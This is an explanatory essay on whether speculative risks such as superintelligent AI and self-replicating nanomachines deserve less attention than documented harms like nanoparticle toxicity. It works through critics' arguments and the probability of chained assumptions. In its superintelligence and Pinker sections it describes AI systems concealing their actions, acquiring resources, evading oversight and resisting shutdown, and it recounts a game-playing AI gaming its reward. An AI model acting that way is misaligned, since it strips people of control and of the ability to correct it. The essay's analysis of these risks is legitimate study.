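# The argument that superintelligence and grey goo rest on too many assumptions to outrank near-term material and health risks

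## Superintelligence, grey goo and near-term material harms

A foundation or government agency that wants to reduce the dangers of new technology cannot afford to address all of them. It might fund a study of factory workers who breathe in carbon nanotubes, hollow carbon fibres thousands of times thinner than a hair that already reinforce some tennis rackets. It might instead fund research on how people could keep control of an AI system far more capable than they are, or on how to prevent an accident with bacterium-sized machines that copy themselves, although neither technology exists today.

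Some scientists, philosophers and commentators think the funder should help the workers first. They argue that a catastrophe from superintelligent AI or self-replicating nanomachines would require many untested assumptions to all be true, whereas toxic materials and disease already hurt people.

Britain faced a version of this choice in the early 2000s. In his talk *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction* (2003), the science writer Philip Ball said the British science minister's worries about nanotechnology centred on "grey goo", the runaway spread of self-copying machines. The government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the whole field. Their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), called for immediate research on a more ordinary concern, the effects of very small particles on health and the environment.

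Enthusiasts for radical nanotechnology also accept that attention is limited, but they disagree with critics about which problems are illusory. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that introduced grey goo to the public, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described people who worry about technology and the future as "a limited resource". *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a later text from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, similarly warns against squandering attention on trivial or illusory problems.

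### Superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a paper from the late 1990s, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the most capable people in almost every area, from dealing with others to making wise judgements and having original scientific ideas. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not a superintelligence, because it excels only at chess. The definition does not specify how the intellect works, but in practice the debate is about AI.

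*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill they introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, defines superintelligence more broadly than Bostrom does. It includes any AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. An AI about as able as a competent professional in most fields would meet the first part of this definition but not Bostrom's. Two people who expect much the same future can therefore give very different probabilities for "superintelligence". The arguments about catastrophe mostly concern systems in Bostrom's stricter sense.

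In rough outline, the feared scenario begins when developers build AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work, including designing better AI, which speeds up progress. The resulting system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Since it plans better than they do, it can acquire money, computers and influence, conceal what it is doing and prevent anyone from switching it off. People lose control of their future and possibly lose their lives. Drexler described much of this in 1986, including AI systems that build better AI systems, and wrote that advanced AI might gain enough knowledge and power "to displace us". Drexler also worried that even if AI obeyed, governments could use it to conquer other countries or to do without their own citizens.

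The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a team of experts wrote with guidance from more than 100 independent specialists, calls this scenario "loss of control". Regaining control could be expensive or impossible. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a post on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, lists the abilities that would make loss of control possible: evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and resisting attempts at shutdown. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals that also summarised the report, some experts consider the scenario implausible, while others think it likely enough to matter.

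### Assemblers and grey goo

The idea of grey goo begins with a proposed machine that Drexler named the assembler. It would be a programmable, nanometre-scale device (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) that builds objects by bonding atoms or molecules into place, a few at a time. The nearest natural equivalent is the ribosome, the part of a living cell that links amino acids into proteins by following genetic instructions. Ribosomes can make only proteins, but Drexler expected assemblers to make almost anything that the laws of nature allow, "including more assemblers".

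Drexler thought assemblers, machines that build objects atom by atom, were possible mainly because cells already contain working molecular machinery. Many scientists doubt that the step from ribosomes to assemblers is feasible. Even if it is, grey goo would require assemblers that can also copy themselves outdoors from whatever material they find there. An assembler that could only build products such as chairs or computers would not pose an existential threat.

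Drexler imagined tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" that outcompete real bacteria, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People in the field were already calling this the "gray goo problem". The replicators need not be grey or gooey; the name was meant to stress that they could win an evolutionary contest and still be worth less, Drexler wrote, than "a single species of crabgrass".

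The speed comes from doubling, as one machine makes two, two make four, and so on. Suppose the first replicator weighs as much as a bacterium, about a trillionth of a gram, and all living things together weigh on the order of 10¹⁵ kilograms. That is about 10³⁰ times as much, or roughly 2¹⁰⁰, so the replicators would equal the mass of all living things after about a hundred doublings. Ball cited an estimate that replicators could convert the biosphere in three or four hours, which would require a new generation about every two minutes. With half an hour per generation, the process would take about two days. Both times assume that the machines never run short of raw material or energy, and that nothing stops them.

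The idea reached a wide public in 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Wired* that some technologies might be too dangerous to pursue. Michael Crichton's best-selling novel *Prey* followed. In a letter that opens the anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), Drexler wrote that manufacturers would not need tiny self-replicating machines after all, because desktop-sized factories would be simpler and more efficient. That weakens the case that anyone would build a replicator by accident while trying to make something useful, but it has less bearing on whether someone could build one on purpose.

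### Engineered nanomaterials

The word "nanotechnology" covers both assemblers and the powders and fibres already on sale, which has caused much confusion. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that reviewed Drexler's proposals as a possible funding area, distinguished between the two. Carbon nanotubes count as nanotechnology in the broad sense, but they do not allow anyone to manufacture large objects under programmed control. They also cannot copy themselves, so any harm they do comes from their properties as a substance.

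An engineered nanomaterial is a manufactured material with at least one dimension of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. Regulators need a more exact definition. According to the German risk-assessment institute BfR, the European Commission's 2022 definition covers solid particles when at least half of them, by number, have one or more external dimensions between 1 and 100 nanometres. Rods, tubes and plates that are thinner than 1 nanometre in some directions also count towards that half, because the definition would otherwise exclude long fibres and wide sheets one atom thick.

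Many uses of nanotechnology are ordinary. Ball's examples include titanium dioxide particles in sunscreen, which absorb ultraviolet light without leaving a white film, and coatings that help glass clean itself. *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004) adds stain-resistant trousers. Milk, as the article points out, is full of natural protein particles in the same size range, so small size alone does not make a substance dangerous.

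Making particles smaller can change how a familiar substance behaves in the body, partly because it increases their surface area per gram. Solid particles react chemically with living tissue at their surface, and the same mass of material has far more surface when it is finely divided. For spheres, the surface area per gram is 6 divided by the product of density and diameter. A gram of a mineral with a density of 4 grams per cubic centimetre has about 0.15 square metres of surface as grains 10 micrometres across, and about 75 square metres, five hundred times as much, as grains 20 nanometres across. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reports in *About Nanotechnology* that particles of low solubility are more toxic, mass for mass, when they are nanoparticles, and that surface area and surface chemistry are strong indicators of the response in cells and animals.

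Size also affects where a particle goes in the body. According to the CDC's *Nanotechnology Research at NIOSH*, an account of work at its occupational-safety institute, very small particles can reach the deepest parts of the lungs, and some move on to other organs. These concerns are mainly about airborne dust. A powder that is hazardous to workers who inhale it may be much less hazardous in a cream or embedded in plastic.

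A material's shape can matter as much to health as its chemistry. Physics World gave the example of serpentine, a mineral that is harmless in a form made of flat sheets of atoms. Chrysotile asbestos is chemically the same, but its sheets roll up into nanoscale tubes, and exposure to these has killed a great many people through lung cancer and other diseases. Carbon nanotubes are also a rolled-up form of a harmless sheet material, graphite. This resemblance is a reason to test nanotubes and handle them carefully, but it does not establish that they cause the same diseases. Near-term material harms therefore include both the documented harms of materials such as asbestos and the suspected harms of newer ones.

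### Probability and expected value

Anyone can test a weather forecaster's 30 per cent chance of rain against the record of past forecasts by checking whether it rained on about three in ten of the days given that figure. No such record exists for grey goo or superintelligence, so a probability for either expresses a degree of confidence, which may rest on good reasons or poor ones.

Conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. Suppose a commuter misses the bus on 10 mornings out of 100 and arrives late for work on 8 of those 10. The probability of arriving late, given a missed bus, is 8 in 10. The probability that the commuter both misses the bus and arrives late on any one morning is 8 in 100, or 0.1 × 0.8. In symbols, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

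In a forecast built in steps, the probability of each step depends on the steps before it. Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer who wrote the foreword to Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, compared looking far ahead to building "a very tall and slender tower of reasoning", and called such towers untrustworthy. He proposed supporting each important step in several different ways before starting the next, and he thought Drexler had done so.

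Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a phone costs $600 to replace and has a 5 per cent chance of breaking this year, the expected loss is $30. Insurance at $50 a year costs more than it pays out on average, but someone who could not find $600 at short notice might sensibly buy it anyway.

### Four questions about any danger

A funder comparing dangers needs to know how likely each harm is, how strong the evidence for it is, how bad it would be, and how much extra spending would help. A funder can easily answer one of these questions and wrongly assume that the answer settles the others.

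People often confuse how probable a claim is with how much evidence there is about it. A person might reasonably put the chance of heads at 50 per cent both for a coin that has come up heads in about half of a thousand tosses and for a bent coin that nobody has ever tossed. A few dozen tosses could overturn the second estimate but would barely move the first. Similarly, showing that an assumption is untested doesn't show that it is improbable, which takes a further reason. Ball offered such reasons about grey goo in 2003, arguing that Drexler's machines far exceeded what science could do and that no one was seriously trying to make them.

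The evidence on near-term risks also has gaps. The CDC states that the occupational risks of nanomaterials "are not yet clearly understood", and that the limited evidence available suggests caution. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A lack of evidence makes the decision harder, but it does not automatically favour doing nothing.

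The risks also differ in severity. A toxic fibre can kill very many people, as asbestos has, but mostly those exposed to it, and a government can ban it and compensate the victims. Drexler wrote that replicators could in principle destroy all life starting from "a single speck made of ordinary elements". If that happened, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. A harm of that size can have a large expected loss even if it is very improbable.

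The funder still needs to know the marginal risk reduction, which is how much one more unit of spending, such as another million dollars, would lower a risk's probability. A tenth smoke alarm in a house does almost nothing to reduce the risk of dying in a fire, even though the first reduced it substantially and fire is just as deadly as before. Some ways to reduce the risks from nanomaterials are clear. Employers can substitute a safer particle by changing its size, shape or coating, and can train the people who handle it. A programme to stop people from building a replicator would achieve little if nobody is trying to build one. Measures to reduce the risk from superintelligence include the federal monitoring of advanced AI that Sanders and Casar propose, but how far such measures would lower the risk is disputed.

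A hypothetical example shows how much depends on this last question. Suppose one grant would lower the chance of a disaster that kills a million people from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, saving 1,000 lives in expectation. Another would lower the chance of a harm that kills a thousand people from 50 per cent to 40 per cent, saving 100 lives in expectation. The first grant is the better use of money. But if it is a hundred times less effective than its backers believed, it saves only 10 lives in expectation, and the second grant is better.

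## The argument and who has made it

Critics of speculative risks rarely set out their whole argument in one place. Taken together, their reports, essays and talks give an argument with six steps:

1. The catastrophe happens only if a long chain of assumptions, or links, all hold.
2. Nobody has tested most of these links.
3. The catastrophe is therefore improbable, or nobody can say how probable it is.
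4. Money, expertise and attention are limited, so whatever one danger receives is unavailable for others.
5. Strong evidence exists for other harms, such as those from toxic materials and disease, and people know ways to reduce them.
6. Those harms should therefore come first.

Steps 3 and 6 are conclusions, and the other four are premises. Step 3 contains two different conclusions, because a catastrophe of unknown probability is not necessarily improbable.

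The argument has three versions, depending on which reason a critic gives for ranking the catastrophe below other harms.

| Version | Reason for ranking the catastrophe lower | Premises it uses | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbability | The links are very unlikely to all hold | 1, 4 and 5 | Grounds for thinking some links unlikely, and a harm that is not large enough to outweigh the low probability |
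| Lack of evidence | Nobody has good grounds for estimating the probability | 2, 4 and 5 | A rule that well-evidenced harms take precedence over poorly evidenced ones |
| Displacement | Concern about the catastrophe takes money and attention from known harms | 4 and 5 | Evidence that the money and attention would otherwise go to those harms |

Only the improbability version needs a long chain of assumptions. The lack-of-evidence version needs just one essential assumption to be unsupported. The displacement version does not require the catastrophe to be unlikely. A funder who put its chance at one in ten could still prefer to pay for clean water if worrying about the catastrophe used up money and achieved nothing.

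### Grey goo as a distraction

In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering applied the argument to grey goo. In an annex to their report on nanotechnology, they gave physical reasons for doubting the scenario, asked whether it was a distraction, and directed regulators to "more pressing concerns". Drexler himself told the report's working group that grey goo was the wrong issue to focus on.

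The report recommended rules to control exposure to nanoparticles. A regulator can measure dust in a factory and set a limit on it, but nobody had built a replicator, so there was no manufacturer to license and no exposure to measure. The recommendation would have made sense even to someone who thought replicators might arrive in fifty years.

Drexler also made the point in print. The letter *You have been 'grey gooed'* in Times Higher Education summarises a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix and calls the scenario "an obsolete distraction". His reason, as in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, is that manufacturers do not need self-copying machines. According to the University of Toronto Magazine, he and Phoenix also complained that scaremongering about grey goo had diverted attention from real safety concerns.

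Drexler is the person most closely associated with grey goo, so his telling people to stop worrying about it carries some weight. But he also had an interest in saying so, because the scenario was frightening people away from a technology he wanted to see developed. He and the working group also disagreed about what grey goo was a distraction from. The working group wanted more attention for particles already on the market, whereas Drexler wrote in his letter that advanced nanotechnologies, which do not yet exist, "raise serious concerns". His testimony therefore supports ranking accidental grey goo below other dangers, but not a general rule that speculative dangers should wait.

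Andrew Maynard worked on the risks of nanotechnology in the early 2000s. In an article with a co-author, he recalls that period's emphasis on tangible problems such as health and environmental effects, regulation and public involvement, and likens it to today's growing focus on the immediate risks of AI. The comparison is a useful lesson in how to manage a new technology, but it does not show that superintelligence is as unlikely as grey goo, because that depends on facts about AI.

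### Nordmann's "if and then"

Alfred Nordmann, a German philosopher and historian of science, gives the fullest philosophical statement of the argument in *If and Then* (2007). He describes a habit he calls the "if and then" syndrome, in which someone treats a development that might happen as if it were certain to happen, and so concludes that its consequences demand attention now. It is reasonable to ask whether, if people ever learned to stop ageing, withholding the treatment would amount to murder. Nordmann objects when this turns into the claim that anyone who doubts today's research on ageing is complicit in murder.

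Nordmann writes mainly about technologies that would remove human limits, such as machines linked to the mind, not about grey goo. But he finds the same habit in calls to reorganise economies for the abundance that molecular manufacturing might bring, and in proposals to change criminal law so courts can hold intelligent machines responsible. He criticises those who fear such futures as much as those who welcome them, because both lend those futures credibility.

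One of Nordmann's three criticisms of this kind of debate, which he calls speculative ethics, is that its forecasts depend on credulity and sleight of hand. His example is devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. In 2002 patients could transmit 2 bits of information a minute, and four years later they could transmit 40, or about five letters. The draft minutes of a workshop contain a forecast that, with similar progress, patients would reach close to the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that spelling by concentration is not an early stage of transmitting thoughts, so there was no trend to extend. He also warns against assuming that engineers can build whatever the laws of nature do not forbid. That warning applies to assemblers, which Drexler defended largely by arguing that the laws of nature allow them.

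Another criticism, the displacement version of the argument, is that ethical concern is scarce, and people who devote it to implausible futures neglect developments that need it now. Nordmann points out that ethicists who had been waiting for a genuine problem in nanotechnology eventually got one, the toxicity of nanoparticles, which prompted new thinking about how to govern uncertain risks.

Nordmann's remaining criticism is that the questions themselves make no sense. If technology changes what people are and what they value, an ethicist could judge that future by appealing to a fixed human nature, but history gives little reason to believe in one. Today's values may no longer apply, and imposing them on future people would be paternalistic. An ethicist who leaves future people to their own choices has given up on judging. Nordmann would rather ask why anyone should accept a particular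 promise about technology now. His criticism is a serious difficulty for debates about enhanced humans, but it has little force against worries about extinction, because people with very different values can agree that being killed by replicators would be bad.

Nordmann accepts some warnings about the future, and he contrasts speculative ethics with the response to global warming. The claim that the Netherlands will be under water in a few decades if current trends continue is also conditional. But people responded by asking whether the trends were real and whether anyone could stop them, rather than by calling for an ethics of life under water. They could look for answers in present conditions, without assuming breakthroughs in basic science.

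Superintelligence now does better on this test than grey goo. No trend observable today would lead to machines that consume the biosphere if it continued. In 2007 the same was arguably true of superintelligence. It is much less true now, because companies are openly trying to build AI that exceeds human ability, and researchers can measure what each new system can do. Later steps in the argument remain uncertain, including whether such a system would pursue harmful goals, but more of its assumptions are now questions about the present.

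Nordmann discusses AI once, when he accuses Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. Bostrom had written that assuming human-level AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was "at least as unwarranted" as assuming the opposite. He added that any picture of 2050 without such AI rests on a big assumption that could turn out to be false. Nordmann compares this argument to the demand that schools teach creationism because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution.

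Nordmann is right that a danger doesn't deserve serious attention merely because it can't be ruled out, since the list of such dangers would be endless. But Bostrom is also right that leaving AI out of a forecast is itself a forecast, and needs reasons as much as including it does. Nordmann's objection shows that Bostrom had not established a probability, but not that the probability was low. It therefore supports the lack-of-evidence version of the argument but doesn't affect the improbability version.

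### The opportunity cost of speculation

Two years later Nordmann and Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science policy, developed Nordmann's point that concern is scarce. *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) begins with a 2003 warning from three researchers in Toronto that ethics was lagging behind the science of nanotechnology. By 2009 the ethics of nanotechnology had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. Nordmann and Rip thought that too much of this work concerned remote possibilities, and that a new gap had opened between ethics and the technology people were developing.

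They give two examples. Ethicists had discussed the privacy problems of brain implants that could read thoughts, although nobody knew enough about how the brain adapts to implants to predict what such devices would do. Ethicists had mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, which already helped patients with Parkinson's disease and could alter moods and even personalities. They also worried that new tests would diagnose diseases that doctors could not treat, but paid less attention to remote monitoring, which was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals.

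These examples show that some important topics received little attention, but not that speculation was the cause. Ethicists who had never heard of thought-reading implants might have written about something else, or might not have entered the field. Nordmann and Rip themselves say that visionary promises attract ethicists to nanotechnology, which suggests that the amount of attention ethicists give the field is not completely fixed.

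They want people to discuss the quality of promises about technology and to hold those who make them to account. They also want ethicists to treat nanotechnology as several technologies rather than one, since antibacterial surfaces and regenerative medicine raise different questions. Otherwise, they warn, worries about the most futuristic visions may make people wary of all work in the field. Neither proposal would ban speculation, and a funder could adopt both and still pay for some research on remote dangers.

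In a 2007 book on nanoethics, the editors had already defended speculation on the grounds that even remote scenarios "appear so disruptive that they merit consideration". Nordmann and Rip answer that this overlooks what else the same effort could achieve. Defenders of speculative ethics can reply that how much of value depends on a topic matters much more than whether it is speculative, and that preparing for a severe outcome can be worthwhile even when it is very unlikely. They can add that if ethicists waited until a technology was certain to arrive, scientists would have no ethical guidance while developing it.

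This reply works well against the improbability version. A hospital keeps a backup generator even though the mains supply rarely fails, so a low probability alone does not determine what to prepare for. The reply works less well against the lack-of-evidence version. The hospital knows roughly how often the power fails and exactly what a generator does, whereas someone preparing for a machine that nobody knows how to build can't easily tell which preparations would help. On displacement, the reply is that limited attention should go where it does the most good. Nordmann and Rip could agree with that but would still disagree with the defenders of speculation about where attention does the most good.

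### Six premises and five assumptions about AI

The web developer Maciej Ceglowski applied the argument to AI in a talk, *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). He listed six premises that he thought Bostrom's book of the same name needed. The first two are that thinking minds exist and that the brain is ordinary matter, which engineers could in principle imitate with electronics. The next two are that minds far more intelligent than ours are possible and that computers can still become much smaller and faster. The fifth is that an AI would run at electronic speed and could move into a redesigned version of itself without relearning everything. The last is that an AI would want to improve itself, whatever its other goals.

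The first three of the six premises are secure enough that they do little to weaken the argument. Ceglowski calls the first a simple observation and says that most people will find the second easy to accept. He even argues for the third. Before people built motorcycles, someone who met a cheetah might have thought that nothing could go faster, and evolution may similarly have stopped well short of the cleverest possible mind.

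Ceglowski objects mainly to the last two premises and to an assumption his list leaves out, that greater intelligence brings power over others. He says Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat a population of emus in the 1930s. He also argues that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make microchips again, because much of what looks like individual intelligence belongs to a whole civilisation. He adds that a clever mind may not want power, or much of anything, and gives the example of the most intelligent person he ever met, who spent his time smoking cannabis and playing video games.

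These examples show that intelligence does not always bring control. They are less reassuring about the long run, since people can't always make a cat obey but largely decide where cats live and whether they breed. An AI connected to the internet would also be better placed than an engineer on a desert island, because it could use what civilisation has already built. The lazy room-mate is a better objection, since the catastrophe requires an AI that acts on its goals. But companies want AI that gets things done, so they have reason to train it not to be lazy.

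Ceglowski says that people cannot build even a secure webcam, so they have no hope of giving a self-improving AI a stable set of human values. He means this as a criticism of those who hope to make such an AI safe by careful design. But if superintelligence is possible, his objection supports the case for worrying about it, because careless engineering makes a catastrophe more likely.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) offered a different list. He thought that expecting a superhuman AI to arise soon required five assumptions, none of them based on any evidence:

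- AI is already becoming more intelligent than people at an exponential rate.
- People will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like their own.
- People can make human intelligence in silicon.
- Intelligence can expand without limit.
- A rapidly growing superintelligence could solve most of humanity's problems.

Kelly countered that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it left thousands of acorns, and a calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, but neither is more intelligent overall. He expected engineers to face trade-offs that would prevent any one system from being good at everything.

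Much of this argument doesn't count against a catastrophe, which requires weaker assumptions than the ones Kelly attacks. An AI well above human level at planning, persuasion and research could be dangerous without having unlimited intelligence. It also wouldn't need to think like a person, so Kelly's expectation that AI minds will be alien offers little reassurance. The fifth assumption is mainly a hope about benefits, which a catastrophe doesn't depend on. Kelly's doubts about general-purpose AI also look much weaker now that a single model can write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation.

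*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, calls Kelly's case unconvincing. It does not expect superhuman AI imminently, but considers it almost certain that machine intelligence will eventually surpass ours, "quite possibly within our lifetimes". This challenges Kelly's view of whether such machines will exist but does not establish that they would be dangerous, so it addresses only part of the chain of assumptions.

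Kelly is more persuasive about speed. He calls the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back "thinkism". Cells take time to grow, and physicists a thousand times more intelligent would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Someone who expects an AI to gain overwhelming technology within days therefore needs to explain how it could do so without slow experiments. The objection is weaker against a scenario that takes years, or one in which an AI takes control using existing technology.

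Kelly's conclusion is also milder than his talk of myths and religion suggests. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI takeover above zero, considers it worth thinking about, and supports work on giving AI values that match ours. His argument is about how much to spend on the risk. He compares it to the risk of an asteroid strike, which justifies supporting an organisation that looks for asteroids but should not govern climate policy or city planning.

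More recent critics have divided the scenario differently. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, describes a chain of three links: an intelligence explosion, superintelligence and lethal misalignment, meaning that the AI's goals conflict with human survival. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* refers more loosely to "dubious assumptions" about how life, intelligence, technology and society will develop. The number of links evidently depends on the critic, so a funder cannot use it alone to judge how unlikely the catastrophe is.

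### A finite budget of worry

In a 2018 essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker lists both nanobots that engulf us and AI that turns us into raw materials among the new things people are told to fear. His main objection is that humanity has "a finite budget of resources, brainpower and anxiety", so adding exotic scenarios with "minuscule or unknown probabilities" to a list of real threats can only dilute the sense of urgency.

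Pinker's phrase combines two versions of the argument that are hard to reconcile. He says that when experts give such an event a probability of 0.01 or 0.0001, they are essentially reporting their own confidence. If so, his word "minuscule" also reports his confidence, and he needs separate reasons to call a catastrophe from AI improbable. He offers two. The first is that a designed intelligence need not have the urge to dominate that evolution gave people. The second is that an AI that destroys the world by misunderstanding its instructions would have to be both brilliant and foolish, as would the people who gave it control without testing it.

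Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) describes how AI could go wrong without wishing to dominate people or misunderstanding them. The commentary comes from a Washington research institution that is itself sceptical about the urgency of the problem. Developers once trained an AI to collect points in a racing game, expecting it to win the race, but it went round in circles collecting points instead. It had no wish to dominate anyone and did what its training rewarded. A much more capable system might work out that it could not achieve its goal if people switched it off, and resist them for that reason alone. This answers Pinker's point about dominance and weakens the one about misunderstanding, because a system can understand what people meant and still pursue something else. His point about testing survives in part, because developers do test their systems, but people disagree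 about whether tests would reveal the problem in time.

Some of the harms Pinker describes would exist even with an unlimited budget. False alarms can themselves cause disasters, as when fear of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union helped to drive the nuclear arms race. Predictions of doom can also make people give up. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most of those who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that people should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love. The survey cannot show whether the pessimism or the self-concern came first, but it gives some reason to publicise risks carefully.

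He also recalls the Y2K scare, when people feared computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because many programs stored years as two digits. The world spent about $100 billion preparing, yet many countries and small businesses that did not prepare had no problems. Experts can evidently exaggerate a danger, but people could learn this from Y2K because the date passed and some countries had not prepared. No one could make that comparison after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

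Pinker's priorities are climate change and nuclear war. Neither is about toxic materials, and a large nuclear war has never happened, so his rule cannot be that harms with existing victims come first. Ceglowski worries about surveillance, people who use machine learning to exploit others, and immoral behaviour that careless designers build into automated systems. The critics agree that other dangers should come before superintelligence but disagree about which ones, so anyone who wants to put toxic materials first has to argue for that separately.

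Ceglowski ends the Idle Words talk with a line he attributes to John Rich, that if people all ponder infinity and nobody repairs the drains, many of them will die of cholera. He compares people preoccupied with superintelligence to atomic scientists so worried about setting fire to the atmosphere that they forgot they were making nuclear weapons. Yet, as Ceglowski says earlier in the talk, physicists at Los Alamos did calculate whether the first bomb test might ignite the atmosphere, and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They checked an improbable catastrophe while working on the bomb, so the case is a poor example of one concern driving out another. It does show a difference in evidence, because the physicists understood nuclear reactions well enough to trust their answer, while nobody has an equally reliable theory of how a superintelligence would behave.

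Some organisations accept that AI could be catastrophic but argue that attention to this risk displaces attention to present ones. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence receives while existing models urgently need governing. Whether this displacement happens is a factual question, and Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) concludes that it does not.

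The Brookings commentary of July 2025 bases its argument on timing. It recommends that policymakers and researchers devote most of their time to more urgent AI risks "for the time being", but says that they must eventually face the danger from superintelligence. It cites a survey in which 76 per cent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. It states that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician, and concludes that there was plenty of time to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

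That last claim is now out of date, since AI does a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. The survey result cannot replace it as support, because researchers who doubt that scaling alone will be enough may still expect other methods to succeed. The commentary also calls it extremely risky to develop generally intelligent systems before making progress on aligning them with human values. Anyone who accepts its reasoning and updates the forecast should want more work on superintelligence now than the commentary recommended.

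Brookings and Noema also suggest that the two kinds of work on AI overlap. According to Brookings, research on why today's models do things their developers did not intend may provide clues about more capable ones. Noema argues that researchers can reduce the existential risk by dealing with tangible problems, without making that risk a global priority. To the extent that they are right, the same money can serve both aims, which weakens step 4 of the argument as it applies to AI. Nanotechnology has no such overlap, because a study of what carbon nanotubes do to the lungs would not help anyone stop a self-copying machine.

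## How probabilities combine along a chain of assumptions

El Louadi's chain leading to an AI catastrophe has three links, and Ceglowski's list has six premises. How much a longer list lowers the probability depends on how probable each link is and how the links are connected.

### The chain rule

The probability that three assumptions A, B and C all hold is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

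The chain rule extends the calculation for the commuter who misses the bus and arrives late. For each further assumption, we multiply the total by the probability that the assumption holds, given that all the earlier ones do. The rule works for assumptions about any subject, in any order.

The table gives the probability that every link holds when each has the same probability, given the ones before it.

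| Probability of each link | 3 links | 6 links | 10 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 72.9% | 53.1% | 34.9% |
| 0.8 | 51.2% | 26.2% | 10.7% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

A planner who is 90 per cent sure of each of ten steps should expect the plan to fail about two times in three. Critics of speculative risks are therefore right that a long chain of assumptions can be improbable even when each assumption seems likely. But ten assumptions at 0.9 each are almost three times as likely to all hold as three at 0.5 each, so the number of assumptions is a poor guide to a chain's probability unless we also know how likely each one is.

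Splitting a link in two should not change the chain's overall probability. For example, a link with a probability of 0.81 could become two links with a probability of 0.9 each, and their product is still 0.81. If the overall probability falls when a critic describes the same events in more steps, the critic has made a mistake.

A chain of assumptions also cannot be more probable than its least probable assumption. If one assumption has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the whole chain has a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, however likely the rest are. A good reason to think that nobody could build a replicator would therefore be a stronger argument against grey goo than a list of ten uncertain steps.

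### Links that share a cause

People who multiply probabilities often use the probability of each assumption on its own. That gives the right answer if the assumptions are independent, meaning that learning whether some are true doesn't change the probability of the others. Assumptions in a technology forecast are rarely independent, because a single fact about the technology can affect several of them.

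Suppose an imaginary technology leads to disaster only if five links all hold. The technology has a 0.3 probability of being easy to develop, in which case each link holds with probability 0.9. Otherwise it is hard to develop, and each link holds with probability 0.2. The links are independent once we know whether the technology is easy or hard.

- Each link on its own has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41.
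- Multiplying five of these gives 0.41⁵, or about 1.2 per cent.
- The true probability of disaster is 0.3 × 0.9⁵ + 0.7 × 0.2⁵, or about 17.7 per cent.

Using a probability of 0.41 for all five links gives an answer about fifteen times too low, because it ignores what the earlier links would reveal about the technology. If the first link holds, the probability that the technology is easy rises from 30 to 66 per cent. If the second also holds, it rises to 90 per cent. The probabilities to multiply in the chain rule are therefore about 0.41, 0.66, 0.83, 0.88 and 0.90, and their product is 17.7 per cent.

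Dependence can also make a chain less likely. An early accident might frighten people into taking precautions that prevent a later one. If ten links each have a probability of 90 per cent on their own, the probability that they all hold could be anything from 0 to 90 per cent. It is 90 per cent if the links always fail together, and zero if each fails in a different tenth of cases, because then one of them always fails.

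### Why detailed stories seem likely

People often judge a combination of events to be more probable than one of its parts, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Most participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

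Professional forecasters made a similar error. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the superpowers would suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14 per cent and the second's was 0.47 per cent, although the invasion and suspension together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

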